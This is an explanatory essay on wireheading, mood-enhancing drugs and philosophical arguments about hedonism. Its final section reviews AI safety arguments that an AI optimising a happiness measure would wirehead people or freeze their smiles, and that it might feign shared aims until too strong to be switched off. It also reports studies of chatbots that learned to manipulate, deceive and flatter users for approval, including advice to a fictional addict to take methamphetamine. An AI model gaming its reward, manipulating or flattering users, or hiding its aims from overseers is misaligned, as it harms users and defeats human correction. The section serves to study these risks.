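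The long-term plan is to find out what makes hyperthymic people different. Researchers would use a questionnaire to identify perhaps the happiest tenth of a population, compare their genes and brain chemistry with everyone else's, and design a drug to imitate what they found. Walker estimates that this would cost no more than 10 billion dollars. He takes the figure from a proposal to conquer Alzheimer's disease in ten years, because he thinks the two problems are about equally hard. Alzheimer's still has no cure, so his estimate now looks optimistic. Peter Kramer, the psychiatrist who popularised the idea that Prozac could make people "better than well", reviewed the field two decades after the drug's launch and reported "scant progress" in developing psychiatric drugs (Kramer 2009, *Incidental Enhancement*).

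Walker hopes to avoid the choice between happiness and achievement that Huxley seems to present. He relies on a review by the psychologists Sonja Lyubomirsky, Laura King and Ed Diener, who examined 225 papers and found that happier people do better at work (an average correlation of 0.27), in relationships (0.27) and in health (0.32). Success also makes people happy, but some of the studies followed people over time and found that those who were happier at first later did better. Others raised people's mood in a laboratory and then measured what they did.

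The review gives good reason to doubt that happiness makes people idle, but weaker reason to expect a happiness pill to make them achieve much more. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation between people, and improving someone's mood for an afternoon may not have the same effects as improving it for decades. Walker also mentions research suggesting that some gains in happiness bring no further benefit. He replies that, at worst, we should aim for slightly less than the greatest possible happiness.

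### What twins and Jo Cameron show

Both Pearce and Walker assume that a person's usual mood has a biological basis that medicine could change. The main evidence comes from identical twins who grew up in different families. If one twin is unusually happy, the other tends to be as well. Most studies put the heritability of happiness at about 50 per cent, and some at 80 per cent. David Lykken and Auke Tellegen, who obtained the higher figure, found that a person's happiness was easier to predict from their twin's than from their own income, education or status.

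Heritability measures how much of the variation between people in a particular population is due to genetic differences. It does not measure how much of one person's happiness comes from their genes, and it does not limit how much happiness could rise if conditions improved. Height is more heritable than happiness, yet better food made whole populations taller within a few generations. The twin studies therefore support the idea that changing people's biology could raise the set point, but not Pearce's claim that nothing else can. They also do not identify the genes responsible.

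One case does involve known genes. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, needed only paracetamol after a hand operation that patients normally find very painful. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scottish Woman Doesn't Feel Pain. Now Researchers Think They Know Why* reports that she had no idea she was unusual until she was 65. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) reports that she carries two genetic variants. One is a common change in the gene FAAH, which makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance in the body that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. The other is a rare deletion in a neighbouring stretch of DNA that the researchers named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained 70 per cent more anandamide than that of four people tested for comparison. Her son has the deletion without the common variant and is only partly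 insensitive to pain.

Cameron scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. Her doctors found her talkative, happy and optimistic, and she told them she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. She has been married twice and has two children, and she was fit and active in her sixties. Her case shows at least that someone can live a full life with very little fear or pain.

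It has also caused her problems. She often forgets words mid-sentence and misplaces her keys. She has many scars because she often notices a burn only when she smells her own flesh. By the time she had a hip replaced, arthritis had badly damaged the joint without hurting her. lubio.ch's *FAAH-OUT* adds that she has never felt the "adrenaline rush" other people describe.

Her burns resemble the constant-stimulation column of the table more than the column with 8 added. If a hot stove had felt less pleasant to her than everything else in the kitchen, she would have moved her hand. She has lost much of the heat signal instead of having it moved up the scale. Her scores are also limited evidence about happiness, because a zero means she reported no symptoms, which is possible for someone who is only moderately happy. Copying her biology has proved difficult. Drugs that block the FAAH enzyme have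 failed in trials as painkillers, although Habib and colleagues hope that treatments aimed at FAAH-OUT will do better.

### Would a raised scale still make people act?

A person who is at 5 on the scale with a sprained ankle feels as good as she once did with a friend. She will still rest the ankle if she compares how she feels with how she could feel. But pain also interrupts us and makes us act at once, and a slightly less delightful sensation might not stop someone absorbed in her work. Pearce could answer that a dip might be sudden and striking without being unpleasant, like a loud chord in music. No one knows whether a brain can work that way, and a replacement for pain that is too weak could leave people with burns like Cameron's.

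The size of the differences between feelings also matters. If a treatment raised every feeling but shrank the gaps to a tenth of their present size, the friend would still rank above the book, but by only 0.3 units, which might not be enough to motivate anyone to get up. Gómez-Emilsson warns that antidepressants such as Prozac often have this fault and can dull pleasure along with distress.

Pearce also suggests letting machines that feel nothing take over warning us. People could then enjoy uniform bliss, but they would have to trust the machines to protect them and would no longer have feelings that could alert them to a mistake.

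Young children can enjoy a bath without having known real misery, which counts against the view that joy needs misery for contrast. A more plausible worry is that misery is useful because it makes people change their lives or their governments. Walker points to evidence that happy people are not necessarily satisfied with politics. He also allows that unhappiness may help with certain work, and imagines Suzie, a naturally cheerful artist who admires Edvard Munch and would gladly take a pill to feel worse.

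The evidence supports Walker much better than it supports Pearce. The happiest students in one study still had the full range of bad moods, and Friedman's widow grieved. These people have fewer lows than the rest of us, or recover from them faster. Nobody has observed a person whose worst moments were pleasant, so there is no evidence about how such a person would behave.

### Should mood fit the circumstances?

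The best-known objection to mood enhancement came from *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics. The Council warned that drugs could separate the feeling of happiness from the actions and experiences that ought to cause it. It wrote that "an untroubled soul in a troubling world is a shrunken human being", and argued that shame, horror and remorse are sometimes the right response.

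The Council also asked whether happiness from a drug is really the patient's own. Walker replies that this question confuses the artificial with the inauthentic. If Suzie took her pill, her gloom would be artificial but authentic, because it reflected her values. If someone slipped a happiness pill into her food, her happiness would be both artificial and inauthentic. This is a good answer for adults who choose a drug, but it helps Pearce less, because he wants well-being to be inherited and nobody chooses their genes. People who inherited a cheerful temperament might approve of it, but their cheerfulness might be part of the reason they approved.

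But authenticity does not settle whether a mood is appropriate. Being cheerful at every funeral would be inappropriate even for someone who freely chose it. Walker's better reply is that people in a good general mood can still be sad about particular things. The widow missed her husband and worried about her son, and few people would call her shrunken. If a pill made others like her, the Council would have little reason to object.

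Pearce's proposal is harder to defend on this point. If a bereavement that now feels like −8 felt like 0, or even better than our happiest day now, the mourner could still weep, recognise the loss and seek company, because her mood would fall as far below its usual level as it does today. But someone who shares the Council's view can say that loving a person partly means being open to suffering when they die, and that a pleasant dip in mood is not grief. A hedonist will answer that grief matters only for its effects, such as bringing people together, and that nobody would be worse off if a painless dip had the same effects.

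Other critics care more about effort than about fit. In The New Atlantis, the political theorist Peter Lawler (2004) objected to therapies that let people "feel good without having to be good". Kevin Shapiro, reviewing *Beyond Therapy* in Commentary, noted that the Council itself compared mood drugs to steroids. The comparison is weak in one respect, because an athlete who takes steroids can cheat a rival of a medal, whereas a cheerful person takes nothing from anyone. It is stronger for self-esteem, which is partly a judgement about oneself, so a man who felt proud of work he had never done would be mistaken.

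Walker asks the Council how much unhappiness a good life requires, which is hard to answer. Natural selection set our present level of distress regardless of whether our feelings fit the facts. Most people who read about a distant massacre at breakfast have forgotten it by lunchtime. If mood had to match the state of the world, nearly everyone would already be far too happy.

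## The case that pleasure is not all that matters

The Council on Bioethics assumed that a person can feel wonderful and still lack something. Hedonists deny this, but philosophers since Plato have tried to say what would be missing. Some of their arguments are stronger against an electrode, and others against a machine that simulates a whole life.

### The life of an oyster

In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates examines the claim that pleasure is the good. He gets a young man, Protarchus, to agree that the good must be sufficient, so that anyone who has it needs nothing else. Then he asks whether Protarchus would be willing to spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says that he would, and that he would need nothing more.

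Socrates now takes away everything but pleasure. Without memory, Protarchus could not recall ever having enjoyed anything. Without true opinion, he could not think he was enjoying himself even while he was, and without the power to calculate, he could not look forward to later pleasures. Socrates calls this the life of an oyster, and Protarchus cannot bring himself to choose it. Protarchus also rejects a life of perfect knowledge without pleasure or pain, and says everyone would prefer a mixture. Since thought improves the life of pleasure, pleasure alone is not sufficient, and so it is not the good.

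A hedonist can accept Protarchus's preference and explain it differently. Memory and anticipation are pleasant, so Protarchus may want them for the enjoyment they bring. Socrates has stipulated that the life without them already has the greatest possible pleasures, but this is hard to keep in mind while picturing an oyster.

The oyster reappears in a story by the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp, who retells it in *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003), a workshop draft. A soul in heaven can have the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who is cheerful, successful and popular and dies at 77. Or it can have the life of an oyster, whose only experience is a mild pleasure like floating drunk in a warm bath. An angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes. If Haydn enjoys 100 units of pleasure a year and the oyster a hundredth of a unit, Haydn's total is 7,700, and the oyster overtakes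 him after 770,000 years. A wirehead who enjoyed 200 units a year would overtake him in less than 39 years.

John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, so the value of a life can't be found just by adding up amounts of pleasure. He considered one pleasure higher than another if nearly everyone who knows both would refuse to give it up for any amount of the other. Mill's critics reply that this leaves him with a dilemma. If the higher pleasures are higher because they are more pleasant, then the difference is only one of quantity. If they are higher because they are nobler, then something besides pleasure makes a life better, and Mill has given up hedonism.

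Crisp defends hedonism by looking at how people explain what they enjoy. A woman who drinks iced lemonade on a hot day enjoys its coldness and sweetness. When she reads *Pride and Prejudice*, she enjoys the wit, syntax and characterization, and she may find that no amount of lemonade could make up for losing that enjoyment. The wit helps explain why she enjoys the book so much, but on his view only the enjoyment makes her life better. A hedonist can therefore rank Haydn's life above an oyster's, however long the oyster lives, without treating anything besides enjoyment as good in itself.

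This reply works only while her tastes stay as they are. Crisp then imagines the angel offering to alter the soul's desires so that, even with full knowledge of both lives, it would much prefer the oyster's. He concludes that a hedonist must then accept that the oyster's life is better for that soul. An electrode might alter desires in the same way. If everyone who had tried both stimulation and reading Jane Austen refused to give up the stimulation, Mill's test would rank it as the higher pleasure. Mill could object that addicts are not competent judges, but he would need a way to identify addicts that did not assume they had chosen wrongly.

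### Nozick's experience machine

A year after Smart and Williams published the story of the man who comes home from work to his switch, the American philosopher Robert Nozick described a more elaborate device. *The Experience Machine*, a passage from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974), imagines scientists who can give people any experience they want by stimulating their brains. The user floats in a tank with electrodes attached, seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend, and believes it is really happening. Every two years the user comes out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two years of experiences from a large library. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs to stay outside to look after others.

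Nozick thinks we would refuse, for three reasons.

- **Doing.** We want to do certain things, and not just have the experience of doing them.
- **Being.** We want to be a certain sort of person. Someone who has spent years in the tank is not brave, kind or witty, or the opposite, and Nozick calls plugging in "a kind of suicide".
- **Reality.** The machine limits us to a world that people have made, and many of us want to stay open to something deeper.

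Nozick then adds machines to meet these complaints. A transformation machine would turn us into the sort of person we want to be, and a result machine would produce in the world whatever results we would have produced. He thinks we would still object, because we want to live our lives ourselves. Kraut (2024) summarises the complaint by saying the machine would make us "merely passive consumers of experience".

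As an argument against hedonism, the passage needs five steps.

1. If nothing mattered to us except how our lives feel from the inside, we would have no reason to refuse the machine.
2. We would refuse it, even if we were sure that it worked and that nobody outside needed us.
3. So something else matters to us.
4. Whatever matters to us in this way makes our lives better for us.
5. So how good a life is for the person living it does not depend only on how it feels, and hedonism is false.

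Psychologists have since studied how many people would actually refuse, and whether they would do so for Nozick's reasons. Philosophers mainly dispute the fourth step.

*In Defense of Happiness* (Silverstein, 2000) argues that Nozick conflates two senses of "matter". A thing can matter to us because we care about it or because it makes our lives go better, and caring about something does not guarantee that it makes our lives go better. Silverstein imagines that tobacco companies have made cigarettes so addictive that nearly everyone wants to smoke more than anything else. They want it for its own sake, get no pleasure from it, and refuse a cure. Smoking matters enormously to these people, yet it seems to do them no good. An electrode that produced craving without pleasure might have the same effect.

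Nozick had partly anticipated this. In *The Examined Life* (1989), he says he thinks contact with reality is valuable whether or not we want it, and that we want it because it is valuable. He therefore denies that failing to give us what we want is what makes the machine defective. He also gives an example that doesn't involve the machine. A man is happy all his life and never learns that his friends and the critics only pretend to admire the art he is proud of, that his wife is unfaithful, and that his children detest him. Few parents would want such a life for a child.

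Silverstein has two further replies that would also apply to this man. The first is that people easily confuse different kinds of value. A life in the tank may be unattractive to look at, or may leave human abilities undeveloped, and still go well for the person living it. The philosopher James Griffin says he wants contact with reality because it would make his life better for him, not because it would be nobler. Silverstein doubts that anyone can separate these reasons so clearly.

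The second reply is that our reactions are learned. We come to want whatever has made us happy, and then go on wanting it for its own sake. Deception usually ends in misery, so we come to value the truth. People who pursue happiness directly tend not to find it, as the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick observed, so we learn to aim at friendship and knowledge instead. On this view, our horror of the machine is a habit that serves us well except when we are judging the machine itself. Silverstein goes further and argues that, since all our desires grew out of happiness, they are evidence that happiness is the only thing that is good for us.

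The explanation may well be right, but the further conclusion does not follow from it. Our desires and our capacity for pleasure also grew out of what helped our ancestors to have children, but nobody concludes from this that having children is the only thing that is good for us. In the case of the man with the false friends, people could have learned to value honesty because of its effects and still be right to value it for itself.

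Crisp compares two finished lives, because questions about plugging in to a machine bring in risk and the loss of the life we already have. P writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, and is kind, brave and witty. Q has been on a machine from birth and has exactly the same experiences as P. Hedonism implies that their lives are equally good for them, and Crisp admits that most of us recoil from this. He suggests that we prize achievement because early human groups rewarded it with food and status. He also questions how much our achievements matter, since even *War and Peace* is trivial beside the creation of a universe. But a small achievement can still be worth something to the person who made it.

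D. W. Haslett, whom Silverstein quotes, poses the hedonist's best challenge by asking why something that can never affect a person's experiences should make that person worse off. Nozick would answer that the deceived man wanted people to love him, and they did not. Anyone who accepts this answer has already rejected hedonism, and a hedonist will reply that it describes the man's situation without showing that it harms him. Still, the critic of hedonism has the easier position, since he can appeal to what nearly every parent would want for a child, while the hedonist has to explain why that wish doesn't count against hedonism.

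### How the wirehead differs from the person in the tank

Nozick's machine uses electrodes to create the appearance of a life, while wireheading supplies only the good feeling. The difference is greatest if the current never stops and much smaller if it runs only from 7 to 10 p.m., as Ng proposed.

| | Experience machine | Constant stimulation | Evening stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels good | Throughout | Throughout | While the current is on |
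| Seems to achieve things and have friends | Yes | No | Yes, during the day |
| Really achieves things and has friends | No | No | Yes, during the day |
| Is deceived about their own life | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

Nozick's objections about doing and being apply to both the tank and constant stimulation, but more strongly to constant stimulation. A person in the tank at least has the experience of facing difficulties, making plans and caring about others. Some of the thinking might be real too, since someone who works through a proof in the tank has understood it. A wirehead absorbed in bliss does not even have the experience of doing these things. Plato's oyster objection therefore applies only to constant stimulation, because a person in the tank can still remember, form opinions and look ahead.

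The example of the deceived man, by contrast, is an objection to the experience machine but not to wireheading, because a wirehead can know that the pleasure comes from a current and means nothing. Anyone who objects to the experience machine mainly because it involves deception should find wireheading less objectionable, even though wireheading leaves out more of life.

These arguments are all weak objections to a few hours' stimulation a day. Nozick wrote in 1989 that his question was about entering the machine for life, and that its pleasures might be "quite acceptable in limited doses". Smart's man, who has a job and spends contented evenings with his switch, could accept all of Nozick's argument and still use it, provided that it did not gradually take over the rest of his day.

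A LessWrong post, *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011), gives a version of Nozick's test that fits wireheading better. Scientists offer a lifetime of pleasure beyond any orgasm and promise to shoot the user and the machine into deep space so that nobody can ever interfere. According to the post, most people decline. A reader objected that bliss without variety could not be the greatest possible pleasure, and that a machine would have to simulate a whole world to provide it. If so, a hedonist has a reason to prefer Nozick's simulated life to an electrode, though this depends on how brains work.

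The post also argues that the brain has partly separate systems for "wanting" and "liking", so we must desire more than pleasure. This counts against the view that people only ever pursue pleasure, but not against hedonism as a theory of well-being, because people can want things that do them no good. Another reader pointed out that the machine could also stimulate "wanting", and its user would then not miss anything.

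### Is a contented wirehead's life going well?

Suppose a woman has lived with constant stimulation for ten years. She is healthy, her pleasure is real and has not faded, and she wants nothing else. Before the operation she taught music, was writing a book and saw her sister every week.

Hedonists disagree about why her life is going well. *Hedonism reconsidered* (Crisp, 2006) defends the traditional view that enjoyable experiences share a special feeling tone. On this view she is well off because of how she feels, whatever she thinks about it. A review of Crisp's book *Reasons and the Good* describes the rival view that enjoyable experiences seem to have no one feeling in common, and are enjoyable because we want or like them. Crisp held such a view in a 2003 draft of his paper, but required that the desire be a response to how the experience feels. Without some such condition, an electrode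 that made her crave a neutral tingle would turn the tingle into a pleasure. *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire* (Heathwood, 2006) goes furthest in explaining pleasure by desire, which makes hedonism much more similar to desire theories.

In *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), Fred Feldman defends a form of hedonism in which the pleasure that matters is an attitude, such as being pleased that a friend has recovered, rather than a sensation. On this view, a warm glow from the electrode adds nothing to the woman's life unless she is also pleased about something, even if only the glow. Feldman considers a version of his theory in which pleasure counts for more when its object is true. This version answers the experience machine objection, because the user's pleasure about a novel that does not exist counts for less. But it does not lower the value of the wirehead's life, because she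 is pleased that she feels wonderful, which is true.

Another version of Feldman's hedonism gives more weight to pleasure in things that deserve it. The wirehead's pleasure could then count for less, if a current in the brain deserves less delight than a friend's recovery. Critics suspect that this theory relies on goods other than pleasure, because the value of a pleasure now depends partly on the worth of its object. Feldman can answer that the object adds nothing unless someone enjoys it, so pleasure is still the only thing that makes a life good.

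Daniel Haybron raises a different doubt, about whether the woman is even happy. In *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* (2008) he argues that happiness is a person's broad emotional condition, which includes their moods, how calm and engaged they are, and how readily they respond to events with joy or distress. Even intense pleasure might not change this condition, so a wirehead could feel bliss all day and still be anxious and easily upset underneath. If the current instead made her confident, calm and interested in things, Haybron could call her happy. His account therefore favours Pearce's aim of changing people's usual mood over Ng's aim of adding pleasures.

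Hedonists can accept Haybron's use of the word "happiness". They can say that a calm, resilient temperament is good because it leads to pleasant experiences and prevents unpleasant ones, and that the music teacher, whose pleasure never stops, does not need it. Haybron also does not treat happiness as the whole of well-being, and he gives special weight to happiness that reflects who the person is. By that standard, much would depend on whether any of her earlier character survived the operation.

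Her case is hardest for desire theories, because the implant has changed the desires used to assess it. If only her present desires count, her life is close to perfect. According to *What's Wrong with Being a Wirehead?* (Cannon, 2013), part of us wants the pleasure before the operation and part of us wants other things, but once the current is on, the wirehead sees nothing wrong, or not enough wrong to stop.

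Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a theory of well-being should not simply add up satisfied desires. He imagines a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a very strong desire for another dose every morning. The supply is free and guaranteed, so an addict would have a powerful desire satisfied every day for life. A theory that adds up satisfied desires therefore implies that people should become addicted, which almost nobody would accept. Parfit proposes counting people's preferences about their lives as a whole instead, and most people would prefer a life without the drug.

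This remedy helps with the drug but not fully with the electrode, because the woman now prefers her wired life as a whole. A theorist might ask what she would want if she were well informed and thought it over, but the implant may shape that thinking too. The theorist could instead ignore desires that arose through a process she would have rejected beforehand. Her present contentment would count for little if surgeons had wired her against her will. But if she had eagerly chosen the operation, knowing what it would do, her life might be going well.

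That distinction seems reasonable, but it makes how well her life is going now depend on desires she no longer has. A hedonist will compare her to a man who wanted to drive trains when he was six and is now a happy dentist. Nobody thinks his life is worse because he didn't get his childhood wish. The desire theorist has to explain why the woman's old wish to finish her book is different, and the best explanation is probably that he outgrew his wish, whereas the electric current switched hers off.

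Objective list theories imply most straightforwardly that her life is poor, because although she has plenty of pleasure, she has lost friendship, achievement and most of her knowledge of the world. Crisp replies by imagining a third person, R, whose life is like P's except that R enjoys nothing. R writes the same great novel and makes the same discoveries, perhaps out of duty, but it is hard to see what good any of this does R.

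R's case counts strongly against the view that achievement benefits people even when they don't enjoy it, but it does not show that pleasure is enough. Someone who thinks achievements make a life better only when the person enjoys them can agree with Crisp about R and still rank P above Q. Crisp asks why achievement should add nothing alone if it adds something alongside enjoyment. But things often add value only in combination, as salt improves a soup though nobody wants to eat a bowl of it.

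### Many goods instead of one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, reached a similar view through an argument with the futurist Greg Stock. Stock predicted that pills would give people the joy of scientific discovery and that real discovery would not be able to compete. In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky (2007) recalls replying that this was possible, so he would make sure never to take such a pill.

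Yudkowsky accepts that happiness plays some part in nearly everything we do. But to prove that we value only happiness, someone would have to show that no other result of our actions ever counts. If he takes ibuprofen while writing, he values both the relief and the writing it makes possible, and a thing can be good in itself and also useful. He also notes that if we helped others only for the warm feeling it gave us, we would be treating them as tools.

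Eliezer Yudkowsky places no value on things that nobody experiences, such as a screensaver that draws beautiful pictures in a locked room. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if someone really makes it and takes joy in it. He also wants people to reach their futures by their own efforts, and would think less of a happy future that some hidden power had arranged for them. He values art, science, love, lust, freedom and friendship, among other things, for themselves, and does not expect to reduce them to one another. Writers influenced by him call this the complexity of value.

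One reader of *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* doubted that Stock's pill could produce the joy of discovery, because people who took it would look for the discovery and find none. The pill would also have to supply a false memory, which would make it a small experience machine. If the reader is right, wireheading cannot reproduce every kind of joy, because some kinds depend on believing that something good has happened.

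Another reader complained that Yudkowsky stops giving reasons when he reaches his list, and suggested that valuing these things must make him happy. This reply is weak. If "happy" just means getting what one values, the claim is trivially true of everyone. If it means a feeling, Yudkowsky's refusal of the pill is evidence against the claim, since he expected the pill to feel better. A fairer complaint is that the list doesn't show how to choose when its items conflict. Yudkowsky does not say how much friendship someone should give up for how much joy, whereas a hedonist can, at least in principle, measure both in pleasure.

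The strongest hedonist reply is to accept most of what Yudkowsky says. He describes what he wants the future to contain, while hedonism about well-being is a narrower claim about what makes a life good for the person living it. Crisp points out that this claim is compatible with other values, such as beauty or moral goodness. A hedonist of this kind could oppose a world of wireheads as a terrible waste and still insist that the wireheads themselves had lost nothing. A critic who disagrees has to say that the music teacher is worse off for never seeing her sister again, although she does not miss her and never will.

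## The danger of telling a machine to make people happy

In most of the cases so far, someone has chosen the electrode. Researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep AI systems from causing harm, worry about wireheading that nobody chose. Their argument, which grew out of a dispute about smiles, is that a powerful machine told to make people happy would wirehead them because that would be the easiest way to follow the instruction.

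### Hibbard's proposal

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted to build machines that loved us. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected controlling such machines with laws, because laws are ambiguous and a super-intelligent machine would find the loopholes. He proposed that simple machines first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability permanently into more intelligent machines as their source of reward, so that human happiness reinforced whatever a machine had just done and unhappiness discouraged it. These machines would also learn to predict future happiness and work towards it.

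Hibbard foresaw that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die, so he wanted it to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children. He already knew that a machine could improve a number in a way nobody wanted, but he expected the problem to come from averaging happiness rather than from using smiles to measure it.

### Yudkowsky's reply

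Eliezer Yudkowsky objected on the SL4 mailing list in 2003 that a drug that caused euphoria would satisfy Hibbard's machine, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Hibbard (2003) answered that an intelligent mind outgrows its first rewards. A baby loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles, but as it learns about her it comes to value much more. He added that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice and had never thought of drugging her, or of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

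But Hibbard presumably cared about his wife in many other ways, whereas his machine would have only the reward he gave it. Three years later Robin Lee Powell, another member of the list, made this point by predicting that the machine would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006) replied that nobody would mistake this for long-term life satisfaction, which we recognise in people who are active and have love and meaningful work. He asked why the machine, which would recognise it too, would do something that Powell could see people would hate. Powell answered that he cared about what people say they want, whereas the machine's only goal was to make them happy.

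In a draft chapter from the same year, Yudkowsky asked whether Hibbard's machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused him of contradicting himself by imagining a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny picture from a human face.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replied that examples alone do not settle what a machine learns. Suppose its training pictures include three smiles, which it should seek, and various frowns, cats, boats and cars, which it should not. The rules "human smiles" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit these pictures perfectly. They give different answers only for things not in the training pictures, such as a molecular smiley face. Hibbard finds the right answer obvious because he knows what he wants the machine to do, but the pictures do not contain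 that knowledge.

Yudkowsky then assumed, for the sake of argument, that a machine could recognise human smiles exactly as Hibbard would. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it would seem to work. Once it was strong enough, it could fix people's faces in a permanent smile and start copying them.

Hibbard was right that machines would learn to distinguish a tiny drawing from a face, and present systems do it easily. But a classifier that does well on photographs can still fail when something searches for whatever scores highest, as Hibbard's machine would. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015) describes an automated search for images that a leading image classifier would label with great confidence. Many of the results looked like static or abstract patterns to people, yet the classifier labelled them as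 familiar objects with over 99 per cent confidence.

### Why strong effort breaks a measure

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) calls this kind of failure "perverse instantiation", or achieving a goal as stated in a way that defeats its purpose. He points out that programming languages have no built-in term for happiness. A programmer who wants a machine to pursue happiness has to define it, and the definition must eventually be written in terms of arithmetic and the contents of the computer's memory.

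IEET, a technology think tank, published a discussion of the book that goes through some of Bostrom's examples of how a goal given to a machine can go wrong. If the goal is to make people smile, the machine can paralyse their faces in a smile. If the programmers forbid it to touch the facial muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they change the goal to making people happy, it can put electrodes in everyone's pleasure centres and run them on a permanent "bliss loop".

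The general argument has six steps.

1. A machine can pursue only what it can compute, so its designers give it a measure that stands in for happiness, such as smiles or ratings.
2. In the situations the designers know about, the measure rises and falls with happiness.
3. A weak machine can raise the measure only by familiar methods, such as helping people, so happiness rises too.
4. A stronger machine has more options, and some of them raise the measure without making anyone happier.
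5. The machine picks the option with the highest score, whether or not anyone is happier.
6. Raising the measure alone is often easier than making people happy, so the winning option will probably do only that.

A little algebra shows why years of good results would prove so little. Write the score of each option as

*M* = *V* + *E*,

where *V* is the happiness it really produces and *E* is the error in the measure. Suppose the options open to a weak machine have values of *V* from 0 to 10 and errors from 0 to 1. The option with *V* = 10 scores at least 10, so the winner must score at least 10 as well, and since its error is at most 1, its *V* is at least 9. The designers see an excellent measure. Now give the machine surgical tools, and suppose that some of the new options have errors of up to 1,000. The winner could then have any value of *V*, including zero.

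Hibbard's charge of contradiction fails for the same reason. A machine can know that a frozen smile is fake and still produce one if its reward counts frozen smiles. Bostrom adds that a machine that understood what its programmers had meant would have a reason to pretend to share their aims until it was too strong for them to switch off or correct.

The first four steps are hard to dispute. The fifth assumes a machine that pursues one fixed measure as far as it can. Critics such as the AI researcher Richard Loosemore object that nobody has to build AI that way. Today's chatbots, for example, learn from many signals, and their developers revise them often. The argument is best read as a warning about that design. It includes no estimate of how likely anyone is to build such a machine, or to make one powerful enough to operate on the whole population.

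### Faked happiness and bare pleasure

Paralysing people's faces into smiles leaves them feeling no better than before and probably much worse. Stimulating their pleasure centres with electrodes, if it works, makes them feel wonderful, but they lose everything else. A hedonist must object to the frozen smiles, because they contain no pleasure, but may see nothing wrong with the electrodes apart from any pain caused by fitting them.

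In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) describe how a machine might produce pleasure and nothing else. They cite findings that pleasure is a kind of gloss that certain brain regions add to a sensation. A machine told to maximise human pleasure could use drugs or surgery to add as much gloss as possible to everything people feel. Or it could add the gloss to one experience that is easy to provide, such as lying still on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm take our dislike of this as a sign that we value things other than pleasure. A hedonist can dismiss the dislike as a habit, as Silverstein would, and might even object that hedonium would use the resources better.

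Still, a hedonist has good reason to fear such a machine, because its definition of pleasure would be a measure too. If the designers defined pleasure as activity in the dopamine system, the machine would drive that activity as high as it could, and people might crave the stimulation without enjoying it. For a hedonist, this would be as bad as the frozen smiles and much harder to detect. Muehlhauser and Helm also consider a broader definition, under which anything that works as a reward signal counts as pleasure. The machine could then build trillions of tiny digital minds and maximize each one's reward signal, even though the definition doesn't require them to feel anything.

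The difficulty remains if the machine is given a goal other than pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that a machine told to satisfy people's desires would find it easier to change the desires than to satisfy them. Desires conflict, both within one person and between people, and the machine could end these conflicts by rewiring everyone to want only to lie on the ground. A machine told to minimise suffering could painlessly kill us all. A desire theorist can answer that desires implanted against our will should not count, as in the case of the music teacher. But someone would still have to define "against our will" precisely enough for a machine to apply it.

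### What chatbots trained on approval show

The nearest evidence of this danger comes from chatbots, since no AI system has put electrodes in anyone's brain. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of the chatbots' answers. These ratings are meant to measure how helpful an answer was, but a chatbot can raise them by being agreeable as well as by being useful.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. One told a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week. When only 2 per cent of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with the rest, so a check of average behaviour would have missed the problem. Using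 another language model to filter out bad answers during training helped in some cases but produced subtler manipulation in others. Because the users were simulated and the researchers had made some of them easy to exploit, the experiment shows that training on approval can teach a model to manipulate and deceive, but not how often this happens in practice.

A milder version of the problem reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The company began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. A few expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt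 slightly off, but the company released it because automated tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained a model on those ratings would be rewarding it for flattering users, even when the flattery made them less likely to resolve a conflict.

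Evidence from ordinary use suggests that serious cases are rare. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their values or lead them to act against those values. They judged the risk severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but that could still mean many cases, since a popular chatbot has many millions of conversations a day. The risk was more common when people discussed relationships or how to live, and users rated the riskier conversations more highly.

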